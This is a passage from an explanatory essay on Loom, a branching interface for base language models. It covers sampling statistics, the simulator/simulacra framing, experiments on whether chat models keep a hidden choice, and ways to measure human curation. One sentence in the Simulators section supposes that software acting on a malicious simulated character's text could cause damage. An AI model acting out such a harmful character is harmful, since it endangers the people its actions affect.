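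This account comes from the tool's makers, and the evidence for it is thin. The paper doesn't say how they recruited the five users or what the other two thought. Nobody wrote the same stories in a linear window for comparison, and the page count doesn't show how much text the users generated and threw away. The account does establish that a few enthusiastic people could keep using a tree for months without getting lost in it.

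The paper is more convincing about the interface's flaws, which could easily damage a user's feeling of owning the work. When text was easy to generate but hard to edit or rearrange, users became passive and relied almost entirely on the model's output. Reynolds and McDonell wanted writers to contribute more, so they worked on easier editing and on notes that a user could open from anywhere in the tree. Users had been keeping their notes in a separate text file.

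Passive use has an advantage for someone studying the model, because an unedited tree contains only the model's text below the prompt. Reynolds and McDonell noted that passive use was an efficient way to explore counterfactuals.

In the 2021 paper, a node can have several parents, and a story can even loop back on itself, which suited plots about time travel. The glossary in the later documentation limits each node to one parent, though it notes that text with several pasts makes sense in principle. The single-parent rule is better for research because it gives every node exactly one preceding text, and therefore one probability given that text. A node with two parents would have two such probabilities, which could be very different.

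Writing made with Loom is often shared without its tree. One example is *language ex machina*, an essay that the OpenAI model code-davinci-002 generated from a one-line heading. A person chose among the branches in Loom and made occasional small edits. The published essay is a linear text, so readers can't tell how many alternatives there were at any point.

### Branching where the model is uncertain

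In the nurse session, a person decided where to branch. A program can also build a tree, most simply by branching after every n tokens. Reynolds and McDonell argue against this because the places where a text could go in different directions are not evenly spaced. They propose adaptive branching, in which the program samples distinct tokens at each position until their combined probability reaches a threshold, then starts a branch from each token.

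For example, in the earlier question about the height of Mount Bartle Frere, the probabilities after "1," were 75.29% for 611, which completes the current height, and 23.68% for 622, which completes the outdated one. Suppose the threshold is 90%.

1. The program draws a token, most likely 611. The total is 75.29%, which is below the threshold.
2. It draws again and ignores repeats, and most likely gets 622. The total is now 98.97%, so it stops.
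3. It starts one branch with 611 and another with 622, and applies the same procedure to the next position in each.

About 96% of the time, the program stops with exactly these two branches. Otherwise it also includes at least one rare token, such as 613. The two main heights always appear, because no set of tokens can reach 90% without both.

Now suppose that the comma before the height had a probability of 99%. Adaptive branching would nearly always draw the comma first, pass the threshold at once and continue without forking. A program that forks every n tokens might fork at the comma. If it requires two different tokens there, one branch must begin with a token from the remaining 1%, which is likely to be nonsense. Each branch then gets only one draw at the height, where a fork would have been useful.

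If the program takes ordinary samples and allows repeats, both branches will almost certainly start with the comma. This is harmless, but there is only a 36% chance that one branch will give the height as 611 and the other as 622.

Adaptive branching can produce too many branches in open-ended text. After Barolo's prompt "The study found that", the top four tokens cover only 22% of the probability and no other token can exceed 3%, so a threshold of 90% would require at least 27 branches at that position, and probably thousands. A practical program has to limit the number of branches, which brings back the risk of missing something.

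Uncertainty about the next token is also different from uncertainty about the story. At a character's surname, for example, adaptive branching would fork many times and produce nearly identical stories about people with different names. A "not" with a probability of 2% could reverse the meaning of a sentence, but the program would usually skip it. Reynolds and McDonell illustrate the method with a sample tree but don't measure how much more variety it finds than branching at fixed intervals does.

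The branches in such a tree also differ in probability. The two heights would appear side by side, although one is about three times as probable as the other, so counting branches would suggest that the model produces them equally often. To estimate how often the model would produce each text, the program has to store the token probabilities and weight the branches by them.

### A tree is a sample

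In ordinary trees, Loom draws each child at random, so the weighting problem doesn't arise among siblings. If three of the nurse's four first moves were evasive, three in four is a fair but very rough estimate of how often the first move is evasive. With n independent samples, the chance of missing a continuation of probability p is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Samples | Chance of missing p = 0.1 | Chance of missing p = 0.01 |
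|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 96% |
| 8 | 43% | 92% |
| 30 | 4% | 74% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% |

Most people don't want to read as many as eight children at each step, and even with eight, a one-in-ten continuation will be absent almost half the time. A reader needs 29 children for a 95% chance of seeing it. Counts from small samples are also unreliable. If the nurse confesses in two of eight children, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 3% to 65%.

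Deeper trees are much less informative than their size suggests. Four children at each of five levels make 4⁵ = 1,024 leaves, the nodes at the ends of the branches, but all 1,024 stories begin with one of only four first segments. If the nurse has a 10% chance of confessing in the first segment, there is a 66% chance that none of the four contains a confession, in which case all 1,024 stories start without one.

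The alternative is to generate complete stories separately from the root. The tree contains 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,364 segments, enough text for 272 separate stories of five segments each. Either method can give the better estimate, depending on where in the story the outcome is decided. The table gives the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, for an outcome that occurs half the time.

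| Where the outcome is decided | Tree with 1,024 leaves | 272 separate stories |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely in the first segment | 25 percentage points | 3 percentage points |
| Entirely in the last segment | 1.6 percentage points | 3 percentage points |

Separate stories are the safer choice for most questions about how often something happens, because the investigator seldom knows in advance where the decisive moment will come. A tree is better for conditional questions, such as what usually happens after the nurse has lied. When the condition is rare, too few separate stories will meet it to give a good answer.

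Few people would read the full tree. With 20 tokens in each node, it holds about 27,000 tokens, or roughly 20,000 words, which would take well over an hour to read. Users instead extend the branches that interest them and abandon the rest. The proportions of the leaves then reflect the user's taste as well as the model's probabilities, so the leaves are no longer a random sample of what the model would write.

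### Successors to Loom

socketteer's repository warns that the program is experimental, unstable and poorly documented. Several developers have since built tree interfaces that are easier to install or that work differently.

Loomsidian, a plugin for the note-taking program Obsidian, may be the most widely used tree interface. A developer called celeste released it on May 3, 2023, as a reimplementation of socketteer's program. A plugin directory lists 6,302 downloads across 59 versions, but these include updates and people who tried it once, so it probably has far fewer regular users. *Loom plugin for Obsidian* recommends it for exploratory work with base models. The user can place the cursor anywhere in a note and press Ctrl+Space to generate several children from that point. A side pane shows the full text of the current node and its siblings, so the user can compare them without opening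 them one by one.

Weave is a separate desktop program. According to Code Maven's *weave multiversal writing tool*, Weave can connect to OpenAI's models and can run other models on a personal computer through a program called llama.cpp. A browser version of Loom works with any service that accepts requests in the format OpenAI used for GPT-3. Tapestry Loom is a more recent program for people who work extensively with base models.

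logitloom builds its tree in another way. Instead of sampling whole passages, it expands the most probable tokens at each position, which makes it closer to generAItor and the block multiverse plot than to the original Loom. It works with tuned models as well as base models, but only through services that return logprobs, so it cannot be used with most of the newest commercial models.

Many of these tools can connect to chat models, but the branches are then replies to the text, which may not continue it. A chat API wraps the user's text in a message, and the model writes the next reply. If the investigator sends the unfinished story about the nurse, a chat model may continue it, but it may also offer advice on medication errors or ask what kind of ending the user would like. Those replies provide information about the tuned model, but they don't show how it would continue the bare text.

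### Branching in chat products

Ordinary chat products have adopted part of the idea. ChatGPT lets users regenerate a reply or edit an earlier message, then switch between the versions using arrows. In September 2025, OpenAI added a command that copies a conversation up to a chosen message into a new chat.

These features solve a problem that early GPT-3 users complained about, that a second attempt erased the first, but they are still a poor instrument for research. The user can generate only one new reply at a time. No map shows where the alternatives are, and a copied conversation appears in the sidebar like any other chat. ChatGPT also has no temperature setting and displays no probabilities. Regenerating a reply ten times by hand does produce ten samples, but they come from a tuned model with hidden instructions that OpenAI can change at any time.

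### Base models still available in late 2026

Loom's developers built it for GPT-3, and commercial base models have since become scarce. When OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the original GPT-3 models, it offered babbage-002 to replace the two smaller ones, ada and babbage, and davinci-002 to replace the two larger ones, curie and davinci. It also labeled the API that served them "legacy" and said it had no plans to release new models through it. Microsoft, which sold access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, lists both replacements as retired on January 27, 2025.

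OpenAI kept them running for longer. It planned to shut them down on September 28, 2026, and they no longer appear on its list of upcoming shutdowns, which is consistent with that plan. It set a slightly later date, October 23, for versions that customers had fine-tuned on their own data.

OpenAI recommends gpt-5.4-mini or gpt-5-mini as substitutes, but both are tuned, so neither is a base model in the sense that matters here. OpenAI also plans to shut down gpt-5-mini on December 11, 2026. One of its tables has a column for the "recommended replacement base model" and lists gpt-5.4-mini in place of davinci-002, but there "base model" means a starting point for a customer's own training.

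Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the early Loom experiments on the models that produced them. But Loom writes each tree in JSON, a plain-text format that other programs can read, so researchers can still analyze the branches that users saved.

For new work, the realistic option is an open-weight base model. Several large ones can be downloaded, including the base versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 (2024), DeepSeek-V3 (2024) and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 (2025). The main obstacle is memory. At 16 bits per parameter, the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, takes up about 810 gigabytes, far more memory than an ordinary computer has. Llama 3 8B, the model in Loom's own instructions, needs about 16 gigabytes at the same precision and around 5 when compressed to between four and five bits per parameter. Most laptops can run the compressed version, though the text it produces is much weaker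 than that of the largest models.

A model with open weights may not have a public base version, because some developers publish only the tuned version, as OpenAI did with its gpt-oss models in 2025. When both are available, the file name usually includes "Base" for the base model and "Instruct" or "Chat" for the tuned one.

Even a recent base model is not a direct substitute for GPT-3, because its training data contains many chatbot replies, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 before these were common on the web. If a 2025 base model continues a question in the voice of a helpful assistant, it may be imitating a common kind of web page. An investigator can check this by putting the same question into several kinds of document, such as a letter, a novel and an exam paper, and generating a set of children from each.

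## From many continuations to a distribution over worlds and characters

Sibling branches in a Loom tree imply different pasts as well as different futures. In the earlier example, "The letter was from her" could continue with "mother", "late husband" or "bank manager". Each continuation gives a different sender for a letter that had already been written when the prompt broke off, and "late husband" also implies that the woman is a widow. Early users of GPT-3 saw many such contradictions and concluded that a prompt leaves open which situation it describes, and that the model's output reflects many possible situations at once.

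### Dynamic and interpretational multiplicity

Reynolds and McDonell distinguished two reasons why continuations differ. One fixed situation can lead to many futures, which they called dynamic multiplicity, and the same prompt can also be consistent with many present situations, which they called interpretational multiplicity.

The story about the nurse who gave the patient in bed 9 the wrong dose has both kinds of variety. The dynamic variety would remain even if every fact were fixed when the prompt ends, including the drug, the amount, the patient's health and the nurse's character, because she might still pick up the phone or hesitate. The interpretational variety arises because the prompt doesn't fix those facts. In one branch the patient has had a few extra milligrams of a mild sedative, and in another a tenfold overdose of insulin.

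A single fork can involve both kinds. If the nurse reports the error in one branch and falsifies the chart in its sibling, the text doesn't show whether the branches describe different women, one honest and one frightened, or one woman who could have done either.

Reynolds and McDonell apply the same framework to human imagination and to how people read and write fiction. A reader of the nurse's story is also unsure how serious the overdose is, and each new sentence removes some of the doubt. A human author may have known the answer from the first line, but a base model, like the reader, has only the text so far.

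### The many-worlds analogy

The word "multiverse" in the 2021 paper comes from a comparison with quantum mechanics. A quantum system, such as an atom, evolves by an exact law, but measuring it can give any of several results. According to the many-worlds interpretation, every result occurs in its own branch of the universe, and an observer in one branch sees only that branch's result. The model corresponds to the law because it computes exact probabilities from the text so far. Sampling a token corresponds to the measurement, and the tree of all continuations corresponds to the multiverse. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation*, the introduction to a collection of writings by janus, a pseudonymous developer of Loom, adds that each future takes up a share of the multiverse according to its probability.

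The quantum analogy describes branching well, but the mathematics is different. Physicists calculate quantum probabilities from amplitudes, which can be negative or complex numbers, so two routes to the same result can cancel out. Token probabilities are never negative, so they can't cancel. When these writers say that possibilities are in "superposition", they mean an ordinary probability distribution, which is how Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds define the word in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023). The two meanings are easy to confuse. A reader of *language ex machina*, the essay that janus generated with Loom, complained that it began to mix up quantum and classical uncertainty partway through.

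Another difference is that a branch in Loom exists only after the software has generated it, whereas on the many-worlds interpretation every branch exists whether or not anyone looks at it.

Interpretational multiplicity fits the quantum analogy poorly because a prompt is already an incomplete description. In the standard textbook case, the quantum state at the start of an experiment is as complete a description as the theory allows, and the different outcomes arise afterward.

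### The mixture formula

The *Preface* describes the model's output as a weighted combination of many processes that could have produced the text, because the prompt rarely contains enough information to identify a single one. In mathematical terms, this is a mixture:

p(x | c) = Σ_w p(w | c) p(x | w, c)

Here c is the prompt, x is the next token, and w is a "world", one way of filling in what the prompt leaves open. The weight of a world given the prompt is p(w | c), and p(x | w, c) is the probability of the token if that world is the true one. Interpretational multiplicity is the spread of the weights over worlds, and dynamic multiplicity is the spread of tokens within each world.

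For example, suppose only two worlds are possible after "She" in the nurse's story, one where the overdose is harmless and one where it is dangerous. The nurse is more likely to run if it is dangerous. The numbers are invented.

| World | Weight before | Probability of "ran" | Product | Weight after "ran" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless overdose | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Dangerous overdose | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
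| Total | 1.0 | | 0.25 | 1.00 |

The probability of "ran" is the sum of the products, 0.25, which is the only figure in the table that a token-probability display would show. If the software draws "ran", each world's new weight is, by Bayes' rule, its product divided by that sum. The dangerous world rises from 0.3 to 0.18 / 0.25 = 0.72, although the text still doesn't mention the size of the dose.

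If the software draws any other token, the weight of the dangerous world falls to 0.12 / 0.75 = 0.16. The average weight over both cases is 0.25 × 0.72 + 0.75 × 0.16 = 0.30, the same as before the draw. Sampling therefore pushes some branches toward danger and others away from it, with no shift on average.

These shifts accumulate quickly. If the next token is also six times as likely in the dangerous world, that world's weight rises from 0.72 to 0.94. After a sentence or two, the severity of the overdose is in effect fixed within a branch, and it may be fixed the opposite way in a sibling branch. This would explain why a long branch can be internally consistent yet contradict its sibling.

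Entropy can measure both kinds of multiplicity. The choice between "ran" and everything else has an entropy of 0.81 bits. Someone who knew which world was true would still have an average of 0.62 bits of uncertainty. So 0.62 bits are dynamic, and the remaining 0.19 bits are interpretational.

The mixture reading also helps with writing prompts. According to the *Preface*, janus found that GPT-3 sorted lists of numbers better when the prompt looked like the output of a Python program running `list.sort()` than when it was a plain instruction. The explanation in the *Preface* is that a plain instruction might lead the model to imitate a person who sorts the list incorrectly. In the formula, the Python prompt moves weight to worlds in which a computer does the sorting.

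### Characters and authors

A world in the formula includes the person who is speaking or writing. A threatening sentence in a letter raises the weight of hostile writers, which makes further threats more likely. A spelling mistake raises the weight of careless writers. The writer's identity affects which words are probable even if the model never names the writer.

janus tested whether a base model could identify a real author from a text. The test used two comments on the same LessWrong post. One was by gwern, a prolific writer on language models, and the other by Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher. janus put each comment in a prompt that ended with "comment by" and read the probabilities of the next token, first in gpt-4-base, the base model behind GPT-4, and then in davinci-002, a weaker base model.

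| Model and token | After gwern's comment | After Barnes's comment |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-base: "gw" | 84.58% | 2.38% |
| gpt-4-base: "Beth" | 0.005% | 5.85% |
| davinci-002: "gw" | 1.28% | 0.31% |
| davinci-002: "Beth" | 0.003% | 0.010% |

janus put gwern's total probability at about 92% in gpt-4-base, counting the capitalized spelling. Barnes was the fourth most likely author of her own comment, behind "adam", "ev" and "Daniel", but her comment made "Beth" about 1,100 times as likely as gwern's comment did. Swapping one comment for the other changed the odds between the two names by a factor of about 39,000 in gpt-4-base and about 17 in davinci-002.

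janus reports that gpt-4-base gave substantial probability only to people who comment on LessWrong, although the prompt did not mention the forum. janus did not find this surprising, because the content of the comments identifies the forum. In terms of the mixture, the text had moved nearly all the weight to one small community before the model had to produce a name.

Two comments are a small sample, and one of them was an easy case. In a reply to janus, Jacob Pfau pointed out that gwern had written more than 11,000 comments on LessWrong. Pfau had earlier tested whether GPT-3 could identify who wrote newly collected tweets from random accounts with over 10,000 followers. After roughly correcting for tweets that mentioned their author's name or organization, his best guess was that GPT-3 was right about 10% of the time. That is still far better than picking an account at random, even with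 a less favorable set of authors.

In janus's test, the name comes after the comment, so the test measures what the model can infer from a finished text. Under the mixture formula, the words of the comment itself should also depend on the probable author as the text unfolds. A researcher could check this by using log probabilities to score gwern's comment under a heading that names gwern and again under one that names Barnes. If the model's probabilities are consistent, Bayes' rule relates the ratio of the comment's two probabilities to how much the comment changes the odds between the names.

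### Simulator and simulacrum

In September 2022, janus published *Simulators*, an essay that uses this picture to distinguish a language model from the characters in its text. The essay calls the model a simulator and the things it generates simulacra. The nurse who falsifies the chart and the nurse who telephones the doctor are both simulacra. The first wants to hide her mistake, but it would make little sense to attribute that motive to the model, since the same model generated both nurses from the same prompt.

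The essay compares the model to the laws of physics. Those laws govern every movement of a student's pen during an exam, but a failing grade is evidence about what the student knows, not about the laws. In the same way, a wrong answer in a GPT-3 transcript is evidence about the character in that text. A different prompt might produce a character who knows the answer, which is a reason to test several prompts before deciding what a model can't do.

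Much of the earlier work on AI safety assumed that an advanced AI would be an agent with a goal of its own. A base model can generate agents with incompatible goals, and it can end the scene in which they appear. "Is GPT an agent?" is therefore two questions, one about the model and one about a particular character. If software carries out the actions described in a malicious character's text, that character can cause damage whether or not the model has goals.

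A simulacrum has loose boundaries. janus later wrote that simulacra are physically strings of text, but that people usually mean a particular character, who may cease to exist when the scene changes even though the text continues. The term also covers things without goals. Shanahan and colleagues define the simulator differently, as the base model together with the sampling procedure and a suitable user interface, so changing the temperature would also change the simulator.

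People also disagree about how much *Simulators* claims. janus has said that it mostly states "obvious and uncontroversial things" and gives people words for them. On a stronger interpretation, the model predicts a text by internally running the process that produced it. This can't be true in general, because predicting a text can take a different kind of work from writing it. Suppose a web page shows a hash, a scrambled code computed from a password, followed by the password itself. Whoever made the page started with the password and could easily compute the hash. A model reading the page in order would have to recover the password from the hash, which is much harder.

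### The Stockfish objection

Alex Lawsen, who comments as alexrjl, doubted that the multiverse framing reveals much about language in particular. His example was Stockfish, a chess engine that scores each possible move. Anyone could put those scores through softmax, sample moves and draw the resulting tree of games, and Stockfish would then be a "multiverse generator" too. Lawsen said he found the framing natural and had useful ideas while reading about it, but he worried that it was compelling mostly because people read so much into text.

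Lawsen is right about dynamic multiplicity, since any series of random choices produces a branching tree. The best reply is that a chess position leaves almost nothing about the present open. Continuations of the same game can differ in what happens next but not in where the pieces are now, whereas continuations of "The letter was from her" can differ in who sent the letter. The case for treating text as a special kind of tree therefore depends on interpretational multiplicity.

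However, Lawsen's examples also included PioSOLVER, a program that computes strategies for poker. In poker, part of the current situation is hidden, because a player doesn't know the opponent's cards. Each bet makes some hands more likely and others less so. A poker solver keeps a weight for every possible hand and updates it after each bet, just as the weights of the two worlds changed after "ran". Distributions over hidden situations are therefore not unique to language models either.

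The worlds attributed to a language model are less certain than the hands in a poker solver. The solver's programmers wrote the list of possible hands into the program, so anyone can look up the weights. Nobody supplied a list of worlds for the language model, and they are an outside observer's interpretation of its output.

### Many mixtures fit one distribution

Several different mixtures can produce the same token probability. All of these give "ran" a probability of 0.25:

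| Worlds and their weights | Probability of "ran" in each | How much is interpretational |
|---|---|---|
| One world (1.0) | 0.25 | None |
| Two worlds (0.7, 0.3) | 0.1, 0.6 | Some |
| Two worlds (0.75, 0.25) | 0, 1 | All |

A longer text doesn't remove the ambiguity. At one extreme, an observer can treat every complete story as its own world, weighted by the story's probability, so that nothing is left to chance once the world is known. At the other extreme, the observer can assume a single world in which many things happen by chance. Both descriptions reproduce every number that a probability display or a block multiverse plot could show for the tree.

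A good mixture lies between these extremes, neither of which is much use for prediction. It has a few worlds that each account for many details. For example, a world in which the overdose was dangerous makes it more likely that the nurse runs, that a monitor sounds and that a lawyer appears three pages later. If the branches of a tree cluster in this way, the mixture summarizes them compactly and is a sensible guide to what comes next.

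A compact summary of the output still need not correspond to anything inside the model. Shanahan and colleagues explicitly take no position on whether a model represents simulacra. To find out, researchers would have to examine the model's internal activity. They might search for a pattern that represents the severity of the overdose, alter it, and check whether all the later details change to match. A tree of outputs can suggest which pattern to look for, but it can't replace that experiment.

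### Twenty questions

Researchers can use trees to answer the narrower question of whether a model has settled on one hidden fact. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. A human who plays fairly chooses an object at the start and sticks to it. Shanahan and colleagues argue that a chatbot asked to think of an object does not choose one. It generates each answer to be consistent with the earlier ones, and each answer reduces the set of objects still possible.

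Their test is to regenerate the final reply. Suppose the chatbot's answers have established that the object is alive and larger than a person. The player gives up and asks what it was, and the chatbot replies "an elephant". The player regenerates the reply and gets "an oak tree", which fits the same answers. A person who had chosen an elephant at the start would have named it both times. A Loom user can run the same test by generating a set of children from the point just before the chatbot reveals the object.

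If regenerating the answer produces two different objects, that is good evidence that the text so far had not settled which object it was. But ten elephants in a row would not prove that the model had chosen an elephant at the start, because it might simply favor elephants when it reveals the object. Shanahan and colleagues present the regeneration test as an argument about how chatbots work and don't report how often the object changes.

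*Demystifying the oracle* (2026) turns the argument into a web application for high school and undergraduate students, who might otherwise take a chatbot for an authority that looks up facts. It also cites the physicist John Archibald Wheeler's story of a "surprise version" of the game, in which the guests at a party secretly agree not to choose a word. Each guest only has to give an answer compatible with the previous ones, so the word emerges from the questions.

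For Shanahan and colleagues, the hidden object stands for the character a chatbot plays. A short description at the top of a conversation fits many characters, and the conversation gradually narrows the range. They compare the chatbot to an improviser rather than an actor who has studied a part. Their paper is mainly about base models, although their example is ChatGPT.

### Experiments on unstated choices

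Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, tested this kind of commitment in a game where the host chooses a secret word and the player guesses letters. They first prove that a host model whose only input is the visible conversation can't be guaranteed to reply correctly for every secret word. Suppose the conversation is compatible with both "jazz" and "fuzz", and the player guesses J. The correct reply is yes if the host chose "jazz" and no if it chose "fuzz", but the model has the same reply distribution in both cases.

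The proof applies to hosts who might have chosen either word. A model that always chooses "jazz" and answers every guess accordingly would stay consistent without any private memory, and the proof doesn't rule this out. Finding out whether real models behave this way requires experiments.

In the experiment, a program plays four turns against the model and then copies the conversation into several branches. In one branch, it asks the model to reveal the secret word. In each of the others, it asks whether the secret is a particular candidate. There are five candidates, including the word the model revealed, and all of them fit the conversation so far. The model passes if it confirms the word it revealed and rejects the other four. In a second task, the model plays a patient with a hidden illness, so that a medical student could practice diagnosis.

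Baldelli and colleagues ran 50 games for each combination of model, task and method, at a temperature of 0.3. In the basic version, they deleted the model's private reasoning after each turn, as standard chat interfaces do. In another version, the software had the model rewrite its private notes every turn, then inserted them into the next prompt. The table gives the percentage of games the model passed.

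| Model | Hangman, no notes | Hangman, private notes | Diagnosis, no notes | Diagnosis, private notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 76% | 2% | 70% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 98% | 26% | 96% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4% | 92% | 12% | 18% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% | 100% | 14% | 56% |

A model that answered the five questions by tossing a coin would pass in about 3% of games, so several of the results without notes are close to chance. Four commercial-style memory systems brought no consistent improvement, because they retrieve information from the earlier conversation and the secret was never in it. Baldelli and colleagues also documented the failure in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

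The notes made a large difference in most cases. Shanahan and colleagues had expected this, remarking in a footnote that a hidden monologue recording the object would easily solve the problem. In the mixture formula, writing "the word is jazz" in the prompt gives all the weight to one world. Qwen3 32B's failure in the diagnosis task shows that the model also has to use the written choice correctly.

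These results are good evidence that the models did not keep a secret choice from turn to turn, but weaker evidence that they had a distribution over secrets instead. If a model's answers reflected a coherent distribution over single words, its probabilities of saying yes to the five candidates would add up to no more than 1, so it would confirm at most one word per game on average. In Hangman, GPT-OSS 120B frequently confirmed several incompatible words. It seems to have agreed with any plausible suggestion rather than answering as if one word were true. GPT-OSS 20B typically rejected every candidate, which could come from a distribution spread thinly over many words or from a general tendency to say no.

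*On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether language models keep to a choice they haven't stated, using a number-guessing game and mind-reading tricks from stage magic. In one trick, the model has to imagine some numbers, set one aside, and then move and remove the others until only one remains. The steps guarantee that the last number matches the one set aside, whatever numbers the model imagined. The user then asks for both. A model that kept track of its numbers would always report a match, but a model that never chose any would have to make up two plausible numbers at the end, which could easily differ. The paper concludes that language models fail to maintain this kind of hidden state.

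The advantage of the number trick is that nobody has to know which numbers the model chose. But it tests more than commitment, because a model could choose its numbers at the start and still fail by losing track of them while moving them around.

Words, numbers and diagnoses are easier to test than characters, because a question like "Is the word jazz?" has a yes-or-no answer, while a character can be mostly honest, or honest until the hospital threatens to fire her. The experiments also used tuned models in chat format, so they don't directly measure how a base model continues a story. A comparable test for the nurse would stop the story before it mentions the size of the dose, generate many continuations that reveal it, and count how often they agree on the amount.

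### Whether the interface led to the theory

Accounts differ on whether the tree or the idea of a multiverse came first. Reynolds and McDonell traced the tree to the practical needs of people writing with GPT-3, but the *Preface* says that the multiverse concept helped inspire Loom. Both can be true, since a practical need could explain why people wanted to keep several continuations, and the concept could explain the tool's form. The 2021 paper is the better source on timing because the people who built the tool wrote it within months of building it. The *Preface* is by someone who heard about the early experiences from janus in 2023, while they were living in the same house.

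Loom influenced the later theory. janus wrote that generating the branches for *language ex machina* helped to form and articulate many ideas central to *Simulators* and its planned sequels. But janus said that the choice of branches had "something like a destination in mind", and that the aim was to reach concepts janus already believed to be coherent. Producing an essay this way can help its editor think, but the essay isn't independent evidence for the ideas, because the editor was selecting for them.

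The display may also make the theory more persuasive. janus wrote that "seeing the multiverse destroys the illusion of a preexisting ground truth", and reported in another comment that viewing several continuations at once helped prevent emotional attachment to characters. A chat window with a single reply gives the opposite impression, that a particular person is answering. Either impression can be wrong. When a model has its secret word in private notes, the word is already fixed, and a user who regenerates the answer will usually get the same word each time.

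Agreement from Shanahan and colleagues adds less support than it might seem to, because Shanahan's co-authors were Reynolds and McDonell, and their paper cites *Simulators*. Jacob Andreas took a different route in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022). He argued that because people write documents for a purpose, a model trained to predict those documents can infer and represent properties of the likely writer, such as their beliefs and goals. His argument doesn't depend on looking at a tree, but a tree makes it much easier to notice that one prompt can lead to several incompatible writers.

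## Selection by the person at the interface

Someone who publishes a story made with Loom has usually picked each passage from several that the model generated, so the published branch is the work of both the person and the model. Reynolds and McDonell found that some interface designs let people produce coherent and interesting passages "through curation alone", that is, by choosing among continuations without writing any of the text.

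Curation can make a model look better than it is. Reynolds and McDonell also reported that their users easily kept long stories consistent, although GPT-3 could take in only a limited amount of text, and they partly credited curation. By page ten of the nurse's story, for example, the prompt no longer includes the page that put the patient in bed 9. If one continuation mentions bed 4 and another mentions bed 9, the person keeps the one with bed 9. A reader of the finished story may then think the model remembered the bed.

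### Counting choices in bits

janus measured curation in bits of selection. Choosing one of n continuations counts as log₂ n bits, so one choice from four is 2 bits and one from eight is 3. The bits add up along a branch because the numbers of possible paths multiply. Twenty choices from four make 40 bits, which single out one path from 4²⁰, or about a trillion.

The person does this by reading 80 passages and discarding 60, without having to read a trillion stories. Eighty passages would also make four complete stories of 20 passages each, but picking the best of those provides only 2 bits of selection. Choosing at every step is much more powerful because each new set of options builds on the last good choice.

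Forty bits is the information in 40 yes-or-no answers. Twenty answers, as in a game of twenty questions, are enough to distinguish about a million objects. A person can therefore strongly influence a story by choosing among continuations, without typing any of the text.

### How far selection shifts the output

Recording a person's pick among four continuations takes 2 bits, but the pick does not necessarily change the output by 2 bits. If the person picks by rolling a four-sided die, the text is still an ordinary sample from the model, as it would have been without the choice.

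A person with preferences does shift the distribution. The usual measure of the shift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(q ‖ p) = Σ_y q(y) ln(q(y) / p(y))

Here p(y) is the probability that the model writes text y, and q(y) is the probability that y is the text left after selection. The divergence is the average, over texts left after selection, of the logarithm of q(y)/p(y), the factor by which selection changed the text's probability. With natural logarithms, the divergence is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

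The standard case is best-of-n selection, in which the person draws n continuations and keeps the one that ranks highest by a fixed taste. Let u be the share of the model's possible continuations that rank below a given text. The text survives only if the other n − 1 draws all rank lower, so selection multiplies its probability by n·uⁿ⁻¹, a result that *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) proves in a more general form. With four continuations, this gives:

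| Share of continuations ranked below the text | Its probability after selection | Change in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1/16 of what it was | −4.00 |
| 50% | half | −1.00 |
| 63% | about the same | 0 |
| 90% | 2.9 times | +1.54 |
| 99% | 3.9 times | +1.96 |
| almost 100% | 4 times | +2.00 |

The average change among surviving texts is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The first term comes from the factor n. The second is the average of ln u among the survivors, −1/n, multiplied by n − 1. For n = 4, this is 1.386 − 0.75 = 0.636 nats, or about 0.92 bits.

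Researchers often treated this formula as exact until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample has two equally likely outcomes, as when the nurse reports her mistake in half of all continuations and the person selects only for that. With four continuations, the chance of keeping a report rises from 1/2 to 15/16, a shift of 0.66 bits. With 100 continuations, the formula gives 5.2 bits, but the true shift cannot exceed 1 bit because selection can at most double the chance of a report. The formula is nearly exact when the person ranks every text differently and no text is likely enough to turn up twice, conditions that roughly hold for 20-token passages in open-ended fiction.

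Choosing one text from four can raise the probability of any particular text by at most 2 bits, a factor of four. This limit holds however the person chooses, because a text can't be chosen unless it is among the four, and the chance of that is at most four times its chance in a single draw. A consistent chooser moves the output by 0.92 bits on average. Over 20 choices the average shift is at most 18.4 bits, a factor of about 340,000, while the limit for a single story is 40 bits. The limit is the safer figure for judging how impressive one striking story is, because people publish the striking ones. The average better describes a whole collection of stories that went through the same selection.

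Real people are less consistent than the formula assumes. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) covers a softer rule, in which better options are more likely to survive but the best one doesn't always win. An earlier bound that it discusses limits the shift to

ln[N / (1 + (N − 1)e^(−βR))]

where N is the number of options, R is the largest possible difference between two ratings, and β is how strongly the ratings affect the choice. At β = 0 the bound is zero, which is the case of the die. As β grows it approaches ln N, or 2 bits for four options.

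Beirami and colleagues also show that a text chosen as the best of n beats a fresh sample at most n/(n + 1) of the time. So if a passage was the best of four, a reader who runs the prompt once should expect a worse one, by the chooser's taste, about four times in five.

### The Harry Potter story

In September 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander published *Janus' GPT Wrangling*, which quotes at length from a story that janus made with GPT-3 and Loom. The story imitates a chapter of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a popular fan fiction. Professor Quirrell explains "Dittomancy", the creation of magical books that hold infinitely many possible worlds, and describes spirits that are self-aware only on the page. A slide in his presentation starts to type itself. Harry asks whether the page is creating a universe while he reads it. Alexander introduced the story as the closest he had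 seen characters come to realizing that they were in GPT-3.

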